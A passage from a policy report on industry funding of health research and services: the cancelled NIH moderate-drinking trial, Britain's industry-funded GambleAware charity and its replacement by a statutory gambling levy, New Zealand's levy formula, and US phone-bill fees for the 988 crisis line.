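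Some officials knew they were close to breaking the rule against NIH staff soliciting gifts. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018) quotes an email in which one warned a colleague that presenting to the industry directly could count as solicitation, "which we absolutely cannot do". They also kept colleagues uninformed. In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that a search for industry money had begun, and a senior official who had heard nothing about it asked what was going on. The institute's leaders agreed not to answer yet but wrote that "we can't keep him totally in the dark", according to MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*.

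### Where the foundation came in

The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health is a nonprofit that collects private donations for the agency's research, so that donors do not deal with the scientists they fund. It had raised about $1 billion since 1996, much of it for projects with less obvious conflicts of interest. When the Times first wrote about the drinking trial in 2017, the institute's director cited this arrangement, saying donors to the foundation had "no leverage whatsoever".

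Scientific American reports that the scientists took their proposal to the foundation in 2015 without mentioning their earlier meetings with the industry. NIH found that its staff had broken policy before the foundation became involved, and that the foundation itself had acted properly. The foundation still failed to protect the trial, because the companies had already learned its research question, its design and who would probably lead it. They could decide whether to pay on that basis, as Philip Morris International could when it funded a foundation whose purpose it had agreed in advance.

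To protect the design, the foundation would have had to secure the money before anyone chose the research question or the team. The companies might then have refused to contribute. Officials acknowledged that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so this safeguard could have prevented it.

The arrangement also made the donors harder to identify. The foundation's website named the five companies, but the public trial registry listed only the alcohol institute as sponsor, according to a medical journal editorial that NIH cites. A doctor or volunteer who checked the registry would not have learned that drinks companies were paying for the trial.

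The search for sponsors may have affected other research. The Scientist's *NIH turned down investigators who provoked ire from alcohol industry* describes an email exchange in which the institute's director reportedly promised a drinks executive not to fund the kind of study that had linked alcohol advertising to teenage drinking. The working group found that the institute had cut funding for some research relevant to policy, but concluded that such changes over time were not unusual. Mitchell and colleagues thought this conclusion needed more investigation. If the trial did discourage work on advertising, it would have harmed research well beyond its own biased design, because that work informs advertising limits, which are upstream rules.

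### The end of the trial and the investigators' defence

NIH suspended enrolment in May 2018 and ended the trial on 15 June. By then 105 people had enrolled, and the researchers had assigned 32 of them to drink or abstain. The project had used $4 million of public money and $11.8 million from donors. Collins doubted that anyone would trust the results enough to act on them, so spending the remaining money to finish the trial would have achieved little.

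In a statement that Healio published, Mukamal defended the trial on behalf of its investigators. He said they had designed it with "no input or direction whatsoever from private sponsors", and that no sponsor had contacted study staff about it since it began. He also said that three scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved the protocol. He argued that the trial had enough participants to measure its stated outcomes and included methods for recording cancer and heart failure, and that no trial could answer every question.

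The published emails do not contradict the claim about contact after the trial began. The claim about the design is harder to accept, because the companies had asked about it and offered suggestions, although this does not show that the researchers followed them. Mukamal also told the Times in 2017 that he had "literally no contact" with the industry, but the review documented conference calls. As for the approvals, two new reviewers recruited by NIH concluded that the study's methodological problems alone were reason enough for it not to go ahead.

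Carome, writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, objected that Collins had chosen the members of the working group that carried out the official review and had put his deputy in charge. Carome wanted an outside inspector to find out whether anyone in Collins's office had known about the approaches to companies. The published emails support the review's main findings, but an internal review was less likely than an outside one to establish what Collins's office knew.

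In *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*, McCambridge and Hartwell (2014) compared long-term studies with and without possible industry funding and found no sign of a funding effect except for stroke. Studies with possible industry funding found a 12% lower risk of stroke among drinkers, while the others found a 7% higher risk that was not statistically significant. This evidence of a funding effect is much weaker than that in reviews of passive smoking. Reviews of alcohol and heart disease look more like the tobacco case. *The emperor has no clothes* found that every review with industry connections reported benefits, while findings from other reviews were mixed.

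### New rules and a publicly funded trial

NIH set out its changes in December 2018, though several were still drafts or plans. Staff who want to bring in a private partner must now describe any earlier emails, meetings or discussions of money with it. NIH also said it must make the final decisions on trial design and analysis, and that outside scientists should not help write calls for applications. Staff should present those calls at open meetings. The agency would keep a central record of partners it had turned down, so that a rejected donor could not try another institute.

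Open meetings would have made the early planning of the drinking trial harder to hide. The form is a weaker safeguard because it depends on staff reporting their own contacts, and some of the staff involved in the trial had concealed theirs. The rules also allow money from companies with a stake in the result, provided the institute proposes an adequate way to manage any conflict of interest.

Ending the trial left the scientific question open. A later review by the National Academies, which advise the US government, reached no high-certainty conclusions about moderate drinking. Its summary, *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*, says such certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial.

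In 2023 the European Research Council, a public funder, gave the University of Navarra in Spain a grant for such a trial. Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues (2026), in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, describe a design that differs from the American one in several ways:

| | American trial | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Drinks companies | European Research Council |
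| Planned participants | 7,800 people aged 50 or over at high cardiovascular risk | More than 10,000 drinkers (men aged 50–70, women aged 55–75) |
| Comparison | One drink a day or none | Coaching to drink moderately or to stop |
| Length | Six years on average | Four years |
| Treatment of cancer | Monitored as an adverse effect | Part of the main outcome |

The Spanish team had recruited 7,903 people by July 2025 and planned to resume recruitment in January 2026. They accept that four years may be too short to detect effects on cancer, and say they may need to follow participants for up to ten. That would take more money, because the grant ends in November 2028, before people who joined in 2025 or 2026 will have completed even four years.

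The Spanish trial's design needs examining even though it is publicly funded. The trial tests whether moderate drinking is no worse than stopping, within a set margin. If many of the people coached to stop carry on drinking, the two groups will have similar health, and moderation will appear harmless even if it isn't. Martínez-González and colleagues recognise this risk. They aim for at least half of the group coached to stop to do so, or for that group's average intake to fall by 60%, and they are testing hair samples from some participants to check how much they report drinking.

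## Gambling: Britain's charity funded by voluntary donations

Public money pays for most alcohol treatment in Britain, but help for problem gamblers long depended on donations from gambling companies. From 2002 until a compulsory levy began in 2025, the companies gave money to a charity, best known as GambleAware, which came to pay for most of the country's gambling treatment and much of its gambling education and research. Ministers could have imposed a levy much sooner under section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005. GambleAware overlooked this power when it wrote, in a history published as it prepared to close, that the Act "did not set out an alternative funding mechanism".

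### Five names in fourteen years

The charity began as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment. It became the Responsibility in Gambling Trust in 2004, when it received its first donations.

In 2009 the government, the industry and others agreed to separate raising money from spending it until ministers introduced a levy. The charity, now called the GREaT Foundation, collected the donations, and a new body, the Responsible Gambling Fund, distributed them. A third body advised the regulator, the Gambling Commission, on how the money should be used. By 2011 the government and the other parties had decided the arrangement wasn't working, and in 2012 the two funding bodies merged into the Responsible Gambling Trust.

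The merger put fundraising and spending back under one board. That November, half of the board's trustees had links to the industry. The charity took the name GambleAware in 2016 and appointed an independent chair. By 2018, none of its trustees came from the industry.

### How much the companies gave

The Gambling Commission's licensing code required every operator to contribute each year but did not set an amount. GambleAware asked for at least 0.1% of gross gambling yield. In the first half of the 2021–22 financial year, single donations ranged from £7 to £4 million, according to UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m in first half*.

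Bookmakers had agreed to give 0.1% as part of a deal with the Labour government that deregulated gambling in 2005, the Christian campaign group CARE reports in *Gambling industry fails to meet target for charity donations* (2019). The charity's own target of £10 million a year was less than 0.1% would have raised, and for years companies missed even that. In 2018–19 they gave £9.6 million (GambleAware, 2019). They first passed the target the following year, when they gave £10.05 million (GambleAware, 2020). The largest donor that year, GVC, gave £1.46 million, Gaming Intelligence reports.

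In 2020 the biggest operators promised £100 million over four years. Total donations to GambleAware rose to £19 million in 2020–21, of which Flutter Entertainment gave £9.3 million (SBC News, *Big Four RET commitment sees GambleAware donations top £19m*, 2021). Donations reached £49.5 million in 2023–24, when the four largest companies gave 1% of their yield, ten times the rate the charity asked for. Those four supplied 94% of the money (Fletcher, *GambleAware donations up to £49.5m in 2023-24*), so all other donors together gave about £3 million.

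The pledge ended in March 2024, five months after the government published its plans for a levy. GambleAware's income then fell by 66% in a year, from £86.5 million to £29.7 million, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). Both totals include regulatory settlements, which companies pay after breaking their licence rules. Settlements fell too, so smaller donations explain only part of the drop.

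Services were affected less than one might expect from these figures. Spending fell only from £52.2 million to £48.9 million because the charity drew on its reserves. Its funding for the main treatment network rose by £3.7 million, and it used settlement money to support 10 organisations whose income the planned levy had disrupted. But a charity with smaller reserves would have had to close services while it waited for the new system.

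### Treatment and its results

GambleAware launched the National Gambling Support Network in April 2023, building on an earlier treatment service. The network linked the National Gambling Helpline, which the charity GamCare ran, with regional charities, residential care and a service in general practice. It treated 11,960 people in 2024–25. Half of those entering treatment had a first appointment within six days, and 93% of those who completed treatment reported an improvement. GambleAware reported for 2021 that seven in ten of those who completed treatment no longer scored as problem gamblers.

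These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the treatment. They exclude people who dropped out and include no comparison with similar untreated people. Gamblers tend to seek help in a crisis, and some would then recover without treatment. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* warns that nobody had validated the questionnaire behind such scores for measuring the effect of treatment. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British research, found eight studies of treatment, none of them an experiment.

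The services also reached few of the people who needed them. Charities and clinics in the national treatment service saw 9,008 people in the year covered by its 2020 statistics, less than 5% of a cautious estimate of the number of adults with a gambling disorder. GambleAware itself said in 2019 that less than 3% of problem gamblers used services. If the carbon tax experiments are a guide, publicising such a figure should make a service less convincing as a substitute for regulation.

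### "When the Fun Stops, Stop"

The industry's best-known warning, "When the Fun Stops, Stop", came from a separate body, the Senet Group. Four bookmakers, William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, founded the group in 2014 in response to public concern about gambling, especially its advertising. The group called itself independent, although the industry supplied all its money and two of its five board members. Its main activity was the campaign with this slogan, which appeared on about 40% of gambling advertisements in 2018.

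Van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021), in *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, analysed the group's websites, interviews, advertisements and submissions to government, and found that it consistently blamed harm on a vulnerable minority. In a radio interview, its chair described looking into whether the industry caused people to lose their homes and concluding that it did not, because "there are some people who are much more vulnerable to gambling". The campaign did not mention suicide, homelessness or depression, or the different risks of different games. It printed "FUN" in larger letters than "STOP", even after adjusting the sizes in 2015.

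The Senet Group said the campaign had helped over a third of regular gamblers to control their gambling. Its evidence came from online surveys in which people reported their own reactions. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which checks advertisers' claims, rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm.

*Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised experiments that tested the slogan on British gamblers. Participants received a small sum that they could bet or keep. The first experiment offered them nine 10p bets on a cup final. According to the team's 2020 presentation, *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, people in the industry objected that the stakes were too low, that participants were not risking their own money and that the message lacked its usual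 logos. For the next two experiments, the researchers copied the message from the industry's website and let participants bet £3 that they had earned in an earlier task. *Evaluation of the 'take time to think' safer gambling message* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tests the slogan's successor.

| Slogan and game | Participants | Result compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| "When the Fun Stops, Stop", football | 506 | Accepted 41.3% of bets instead of 37.8%; not statistically significant |
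| Same slogan, online roulette | 1,500 | Yellow version: bet 3.6% more of the available money (95% interval 0.0% to 7.3%); black-and-white version: no credible difference |
| Same slogan, football | 1,003 | No credible difference |
| "Take time to think", online roulette | 2,305 | No credible difference on four measures |

Neither slogan reduced betting in any of the experiments. The evidence that the first slogan increased betting is weak, since it comes from one version in one experiment and the interval reaches zero. All four experiments measured betting on the spot with small sums, so they would have missed a gradual effect on habits or on willingness to seek help. The industry had no sound evidence of such an effect. After the Senet Group dissolved in 2020, the industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, took over and continued the campaign.

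GambleAware ran its own campaign, "Bet Regret". Gambling companies and media owners paid for all of it, and it received £3.9 million in its second year, according to Lottery Daily's *Camelot donates over £240,000 to GambleAware's 2020 Safer Gambling Campaign* (2021). University of Bristol researchers put the campaign's 2019 spending at £3.3 million, about 0.2% of what the industry spent on advertising.

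The charity later moved away from this approach. It launched a campaign against the stigma of gambling problems in 2023 and reported a 9% rise in calls to the helpline. In May 2024, although it depended on gambling companies for funding, it publicly recommended replacing their message, "Take time to think", with health warnings, based on research with more than 7,000 participants.

### Lessons for schools

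Gambling companies also paid for lessons about gambling. In 2022 the Betting and Gaming Council said its members were providing £10 million for a programme for 11- to 19-year-olds, according to Vixio's *NHS To Sever Gambling Sector Funding*.

*The politics and fantasy of the gambling education discourse* (van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and Petticrew, 2022) examined teaching materials from GambleAware, GamCare and the Young Gamers and Gamblers Education Trust. The materials gave pupils information and some opportunity for debate, but mostly taught them to control their impulses and correct their faulty thinking. They presented gambling as a normal activity in which young people should learn to be responsible consumers. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for harm from companies to children and their families.

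In a second analysis, *Agnogenic practices and corporate political strategy*, van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) examined how three such programmes described their own evidence. ("Agnogenic" means producing ignorance or doubt.) They concluded that the programmes distorted an already thin body of research to call themselves "evidence-based" in materials for teachers, evaluations and public statements.

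Both studies interpret texts using a framework that already treats corporate influence as a health risk. Neither measured what pupils learned or did. GambleAware reports that its Scottish education programme trained 4,655 young people and professionals who work with them, and that every participant said they knew more afterwards, but these figures don't measure whether any of them gambled less. In a *Letter to Bridget Phillipson MP* (2025), the Institute of Alcohol Studies asked the education secretary to keep industry money out of youth education altogether. It argued that industry-funded programmes draw attention away from controls on price, availability and marketing.

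### Who did the research, and on what

People who denied that donors chose the research usually said that the Gambling Commission set the questions. The psychologist Jim Orford (2017), in *The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power*, thought this gave little protection. He describes the regulator, its advisory board, the culture ministry and GambleAware as a close alliance at the centre of a "gambling establishment", and argues that an apparent consensus on policy had suppressed debate for years, with academics complicit. If officials already believe that gambling problems lie in a few vulnerable people, they will commission studies of those people without any donor asking. Orford's article is a commentary and does not document any studies that the regulator turned down.

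The source of the money also affected who could do the work. In *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* (2022), a group of clinicians and researchers reported that many British universities, researchers and clinicians could not accept money that came through the charity. They searched the usual public funders and found a marked lack of funds set aside for gambling. Some of their colleagues thought the charity's money was acceptable if researchers disclosed it and worked openly. But anyone who refused it had few other places to apply, so the arrangement favoured researchers who were comfortable with industry money.

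Britain also lost its best source of figures on gambling problems. National surveys in 2000, 2007 and 2010 used similar methods, so researchers could compare them, but the surveys stopped after the 2010 one found problem gambling rising in a newly deregulated market. The charity's donors cannot be blamed for this without evidence that they asked for the surveys to end. A survey that GambleAware later commissioned from the polling company YouGov put gambling disorder at 2.7% of adults, while the regulator's figure was 0.7%. Online polls may attract more gamblers than other surveys do, but a charity trying to please its donors would be very unlikely to have published the higher figure.

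Operators also held the account records that researchers need to study how people bet on particular products, and researchers could generally get them only with the companies' agreement. *Patterns of Play*, a GambleAware study of online gambling that the regulator has since used in its own work, relied on records that operators supplied. This arrangement can produce useful research, but it also lets a company refuse a study that might embarrass it.

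Reviews have not found the strong funding effect seen in tobacco research. According to *Treatment of harmful gambling*, industry-funded gambling studies were no more likely than others to confirm their hypotheses, and one comparison of responsible gambling studies found no difference in design. These comparisons leave out research that was never funded. *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health*, a survey of existing reviews, found no reviews of population-wide gambling interventions that measured mental health, and every one it found that used indirect measures had links to the industry. It attributes this to more than 40 years of mainly industry funding, which left research that concentrates on individuals and neglects products. This looks like research capture without a strong funding effect.

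### The health service stops taking the money

The National Health Service had only one gambling clinic until 2019, when it began to plan more. GambleAware shared the cost of the new clinics. On 18 February 2022 Claire Murdoch, NHS England's mental health director, told the charity that the shared funding would end on 1 April. In her letter, *Ceasing of the dual commissioning and funding by Gamble Aware* (2022), she said that patients' unease about industry-funded services had heavily influenced the decision. Clinicians also saw a conflict of interest.

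Murdoch thanked GambleAware for money that had helped the NHS to open services faster than it otherwise could have. This is good evidence for accepting donations, because it comes from the official who was refusing them. But Murdoch added in the letter that treatment services "do not prevent people being harmed in the first place", and hoped that the charity would continue to join the NHS in calling for heavier regulation and taxation of the industry.

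The NHS could afford to refuse gambling companies' money. Between April and December 2021 the companies paid GambleAware £16 million, of which £1.2 million went to NHS clinics, according to BBC News' *NHS stops taking gambling funds to treat addiction*. Vixio reports that the charity's grants covered less than half the cost of the clinics. The NHS replaced the money from its general budget and went ahead with two more clinics, bringing the total in England to seven. The charities that ran the helpline and most of the counselling had no such budget and continued to rely on donations.

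The Betting and Gaming Council replied that the alcohol industry "hands the NHS the bill" for the problems it causes, while gambling companies had been the main funders of research, education and treatment for over 20 years. The comparison is fair on treatment, though drinkers also pay alcohol duty. GambleAware objected that the NHS had not consulted it before sending the letter, but the charity and the NHS continued to work together. According to GambleAware (2023), the NHS's adviser on gambling harms said in June 2023 that the health service did not want to be the only provider of treatment.

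### GambleAware's defence

The charity argued that its donors had no influence over its decisions. It did not respond to operators' requests about how to use the money, published its donations every quarter and had rules for staff who dealt with donors. It also said that it had called for a statutory levy since 2017, even though a levy could put the charity out of work, as it eventually did.

In 2024 the Good Law Project, a campaign group that uses legal action, complained about GambleAware's funding to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to GambleAware, the commission considered the complaint and the charity's response and found no evidence that the industry had influenced the charity's operations or decisions. The culture ministry had also said publicly that the charity was independent.

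This defence is stronger for the years after 2018 than for the years when people linked to the industry sat on the board. Many critics also made a broader charge than the one it answers. Donations can make a minister think the problem is under control even if donors influence no decisions, and Van Schalkwyk and colleagues object to the content of the school materials, regardless of who chose it.

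GambleAware had more freedom to discuss policy than Drinkaware, whose founding agreement barred it from lobbying. In evidence to MPs in 2023, GambleAware called for tighter rules on gambling advertising and sponsorship, and its research on children led it to recommend stricter limits on advertising, including bans before the evening watershed. By its own account, some people thought it too cautious in public. But its record after 2018 is evidence that recipients of industry money do not always keep quiet about the product.

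### The unused levy, stakes and advertising

The clearest sign of substitution came in 2019. CARE reports that the head of the Gambling Commission called for a mandatory levy and, moments later, the sports minister, Mims Davies, insisted that the voluntary arrangement was working. She was therefore using the donations as a reason not to impose a levy, which the government had had the power to do for 14 years. But a levy pays for services and does not limit what companies can sell, so this shows voluntary payments displacing compulsory ones, not displacing such limits.

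The companies' donations fell short of the charity's target, which led to calls for a mandatory levy, according to Racing Post's *Donations to GambleAware surpass £10 million for first time*. The £100 million pledge came the year after Davies spoke. This timing fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which a company does more voluntarily as a law becomes more likely, but it does not prove why the companies made the pledge. If they hoped to avoid a levy, they failed. In 2023 the Gambling Commission advised the government that larger donations would not solve the problems of a voluntary system and that the system should end.

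The Senet Group used voluntary action to argue against new rules on stakes. In 2016 the government opened a review of gaming machines, including the roughly 33,000 terminals in betting shops on which people could stake up to £100 at a time. The group told the review that voluntary solutions could work "better, faster and at less cost to the taxpayer". The government still cut the terminals' maximum stake to £2 in April 2019, though the industry's campaign may have helped to delay the cut.

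Advertising fits the idea of substitution better. The number of gambling advertisements on British television rose from 152,000 in 2006 to 1.39 million in 2012, according to *Treatment provision for gambling disorder in Britain*. The Senet Group responded to public concern with a slogan that companies could put on their advertisements. By the time of the Bristol research, the companies were spending more than £1.5 billion a year on advertising. However, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues say they cannot judge how effective the group's framing was, and no published record shows that ministers chose not to restrict advertising because of the slogan.

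Companies also made arguments against regulation that did not depend on charity. *Regulatory Resistance* describes how, during the government's review of the Gambling Act, they warned that tighter rules would drive customers to illegal operators and reduce jobs and tax revenue. Donations were close to their peak when the review ended in April 2023 with plans for a levy, and limits on online slot stakes followed. This suggests that donations were not enough to hold off regulation. Growing public concern probably explains both the larger donations and the tighter rules.

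## Levies set by law: New Zealand and British gambling, and US phone bills

New Zealand's Gambling Act 2003 makes gambling operators pay for public services that deal with gambling harm, so they cannot withhold the money or choose who receives it. Britain adopted a levy in 2025. Some American states fund a suicide and crisis line with a similar charge, but phone users pay it.

### New Zealand's formula

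The Act provides for a national strategy on gambling harm, which must include prevention, treatment, independent research and evaluation. Four sectors share the cost: gaming machines in pubs and clubs, casinos, the national lottery, and TAB NZ, which takes bets on racing and sport. The formula for each sector's rate appears in the New Zealand Gambling Commission's *Relevant Sections of Gambling Act 2003*:

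levy rate = ({[(A × W1) + (B × W2)] × C} ± R) ÷ D

- A is the sector's share of all current player spending in the four sectors. Spending means what operators keep after paying out prizes.
- B is the sector's share of the people who seek help from problem gambling services.
- W1 and W2 are weights that add up to 1. They determine how much A and B count.
- C is the cost of the strategy over the levy period, usually three years.
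- R corrects for any amount the sector paid above or below its share in earlier periods.
- D is the forecast of player spending in the sector during the levy period.

Suppose there are only two sectors, machines and a lottery, and the services will cost $60 million over three years. Machines take 60% of spending but account for 80% of people seeking help. With a weight of 0.3 on spending and 0.7 on people seeking help, the machines' share of the cost is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.7), which is 0.74, or $44.4 million. The lottery's share is (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7), which is 0.26, or $15.6 million. If players will spend $3 billion on machines and $2 billion on the lottery, the levy rates are 1.48% and 0.78%. If the lottery had also paid $400,000 too little in the previous period, it would now owe $16 million, and its rate would be 0.80%.

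Ministers choose the weights. The New Zealand Government's *Gambling (Problem Gambling Levy) Regulations 2016* set them at 0.1 and 0.9 from 2016 to 2019. At those weights, the machines' share in the example would be $46.8 million and the lottery's $13.2 million. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement* favours the present 0.3 and 0.7 because counts of people in treatment miss milder harm. Low-risk gambling accounts for nearly half of all gambling harm in the country.

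The current rates come from the New Zealand Government's *Gambling (Problem Gambling Levy) Regulations 2025* (2025) and run from July 2025 to June 2028. The shares in this table are the ones the ministry used in its proposal:

| Sector | Share of spending | Share of people seeking help | Rate 2022–25 | Rate 2025–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in pubs and clubs | 37.3% | 54% | 1.08% | 1.24% |
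| Casinos | 22.6% | 20% | 0.87% | 0.89% |
| Lottery | 26.2% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.69% |
| TAB NZ | 13.9% | 10% | 0.76% | 0.74% |

The Ministry of Health drafts the strategy and estimates its cost. The New Zealand Gambling Commission, which is unrelated to the British regulator of the same name, then holds its own consultation and advises ministers. Ministers recommend the rates, and the regulations lapse unless Parliament confirms them.

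### Has the New Zealand strategy reduced harm?

For 2025–28 the ministry asked for NZ$91.8 million, 20.6% more than in the previous three years. The New Zealand Gambling Commission's *Report on the Proposed Problem Gambling Levy* (2025) advised ministers to refuse the increase. It noted that the ministry had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and found "no evidence that the Strategy has had a substantial impact" on harm. Ministers settled on NZ$81.4 million.

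The number of people seeking help fell from 6,525 in 2013/14 to 3,897 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, annual spending on gambling rose from NZ$2.07 billion to NZ$2.78 billion, before adjusting for inflation or population growth. The commission noted in 2022 that the proportion of people with gambling problems was not falling, so the services may have been reaching fewer of them.

Nobody had measured what would have happened without the services, so the lack of evidence does not prove that they failed. The commission's expert adviser, the consultancy Synergia, called in 2019 and again in 2022 for a review of the strategy. The ministry did not carry one out and blamed health service reforms for the delay. It also planned to cut the research and evaluation budget from NZ$6.7 million in 2019–22 to NZ$5.0 million. A compulsory levy can therefore leave important questions unstudied even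 when, as here, companies have no power over that budget.

In 2022 Synergia wrote that the ministry did not know which strategies had affected these trends, apart from policies that reduced the number of machines outside casinos and limited their locations. Those policies are upstream rules. The number of machines has been falling since 2003, so paying for services has not stopped the government from restricting the product.

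Operators still have a say in the levy. The law requires officials to consult them at both stages, and in 2025 the machine operators' association argued against the increase. Gambling law directs machine profits to community grants, and the association said every extra dollar of levy would take a dollar from those grants. The lottery supported the increase. The New Zealand Gambling Commission's total was close to what the machine operators wanted, which was no more than a rise for inflation. But the Commission relied on its own expert, and the operators were right that the ministry had not evaluated its work.

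### Britain's levy

British ministers used their power under the 2005 Act to make the UK Government's *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025), which took effect on 6 April 2025. Unlike New Zealand's formula, the British levy does not start from the cost of services. It charges fixed percentages, which DCMS's *Statutory gambling levy*, guidance from the culture department, lists by type of licence:

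| Rate | Who pays it |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | Online operators and gambling software companies |
| 0.5% | Casinos and betting shops |
| 0.2% | Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls |
| 0.1% | Family entertainment centres, pool betting, machine technical licences and society lotteries |

For most licences the percentage applies to the previous year's gross gambling yield. The online rate is 1.1%, often rounded to 1%, so an online company with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million. Under the old system GambleAware would have asked it for £100,000. The National Lottery is exempt because it has its own legal framework and already contributes to similar work.

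The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, collects the levy. Its *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025) explains that the Commission sends invoices on 1 September and that companies must pay in full before 1 October. A company that doesn't pay can lose its licence. Companies may still give to charities, but this does not reduce the levy they owe.

Public bodies decide how to spend the proceeds. Half goes to NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments for treatment. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, shares 30% with the Scottish and Welsh governments for prevention. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, receives 20% and passes a small part to the Gambling Commission.

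Murray (2025), a culture minister, told Parliament in December that the levy had raised just under £120 million in its first year, "subject to final checks". That was more than twice what GambleAware received in donations in 2023–24. The final figure may be lower, because UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the 20% research share at £22.1 million for 2025–26, which implies a total of about £110 million. Refunds may explain the difference, because the Gambling Commission decided, after sending its first invoices, that companies owed nothing on income from customers abroad.

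### What happened to services when GambleAware closed

GambleAware had hoped to keep distributing the money under the levy, according to SBC News (2026). The government gave that work to public bodies instead. GambleAware (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would close, and it did so on 31 March 2026.

GambleAware's closure left a funding gap for some of the charities it had supported. The government offered three months of grants to cover it, and DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* accepted applications in England until 30 April, a month after GambleAware shut. GamCare, which runs the helpline, was better placed. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reports that it had built up reserves of £16 million to protect its services.

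Gamban, software that blocks gambling sites and apps, is no longer free for new users in England and Scotland. GambleAware had paid for it through the TalkBanStop scheme, which had given out more than 100,000 free licences since December 2020. Gamban's *Why Is TalkBanStop Ending?* (2026) says OHID excluded Gamban from funding because it is a limited company. New users now pay £4.99 a month or £29.99 a year, while people with free licences keep them until they expire. Gamban is still free in Wales.

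Gamban has a commercial interest in the dispute, and a public body may reasonably prefer to give grants to charities. But a company's legal form doesn't show whether its software helps people stop gambling, and even a small fee may deter someone in debt. These users ended up with less support even though the levy raised more money overall.

GambleAware warned MPs that without a single strategy, support would become "fragmented" on 1 April, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. The charity had an interest in defending its own record, but Wales and England's different treatment of Gamban is an example of the problem it described.

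Charities also lost money from regulatory settlements, which GambleAware had drawn on. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided that future settlements would go into the government's general account (*Consolidated Fund to receive regulatory settlement money*, 2026). This stops companies from steering their penalties towards causes they favour, but the money no longer has to be spent on addressing gambling harm.

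### The dispute over industry partners

In June 2025 UKRI invited researchers to bid for a £10 million centre to coordinate research on gambling harm. The original call described partnerships with people across "the third sector, community groups, industry, and the public sector" as "essential", in the text reproduced by Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2025), a blog that criticises anti-gambling campaigners. Researchers told the BMJ, a medical journal, that the call also said industry bodies were "eligible and encouraged" to apply for co-leadership roles, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict*.

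Campaigners thought this threatened the main purpose of the levy. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads said the themes and the initial policy on conflicts of interest "could have been written by the gambling industry". He argued that companies had always been comfortable with studies of what was wrong with individual gamblers. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025) reports that UKRI revised the details of the call seven times in about two months.

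UKRI replied that it did not require anyone to work with gambling companies and would allow contact only in "time-limited, purpose-specific cases" where the research needed it. It said "industry" in the original call had meant businesses of any kind, and that the programme would cover structural as well as individual causes of harm. Prochaska welcomed the clarification but said it still allowed organisations funded by gambling companies to be involved. The gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, said a board overseeing the levy would prevent conflicts of interest, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*.

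The levy stopped companies from choosing which studies to fund, but did not settle whether they could take part in them. Some contact between researchers and companies may be hard to avoid, because a levy obliges companies to hand over money but not their customers' betting records.

Researchers also disagreed about people who had taken industry money. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said it was generally good practice to make such people wait five years before receiving new funding. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never received GambleAware money, so a ban would exclude nearly everyone established in the field. A temporary ban would give newcomers an opening, but the programme would at first have far fewer people who knew the subject.

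UKRI has since chosen the universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea and King's College London to lead the centre. It has also funded 19 research partnerships and 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence. The programme's published studies will be a better test of its independence than the wording of the first call. They will show, for example, whether its researchers examine products, prices and advertising as closely as they examine gamblers.

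### Phone fees for the 988 line

A 2020 federal law lets US states add a monthly fee to phone bills to fund 988, the national suicide and crisis line, as they already do for the 911 emergency number. The line has received more than 18 million contacts since July 2022. The federal government put about $1.6 billion into it between the 2021 financial year and July 2025, but many crisis centres struggle to find money and staff, according to AJMC (2026).

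*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* reports that eight states had adopted a phone-bill fee for the 988 crisis line by March 2024. *Small Fees on Your Phone Bill Could Help Prevent Suicides* (Mundell, 2026) describes a study published that September in which fees were helping to fund crisis lines in a dozen states. NASMHPD, an association of state mental health directors, lists twelve states and the US Virgin Islands in its *988 Fee FAQ* (2025), with monthly fees of 8 to 60 cents a line. Vibrant, the nonprofit that administers 988, gives a slightly wider range of 7 to 72 cents in its *2025 988 State Funding and Appropriations Report* (2026).

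A small monthly fee can raise a lot of money because almost everyone has a phone. At 30 cents a month, each line brings in $3.60 a year, so a state with five million lines would raise $18 million. Early receipts were lower. Virginia and Washington reported collecting between $3.6 million and $4.5 million in the 2021 financial year, according to *The 988 suicide hotline*. Most states have no fee and use other money. The Beacon's *Missouri explores state sources for 988 funding* (2026) reports that Missouri pays from its general revenue.

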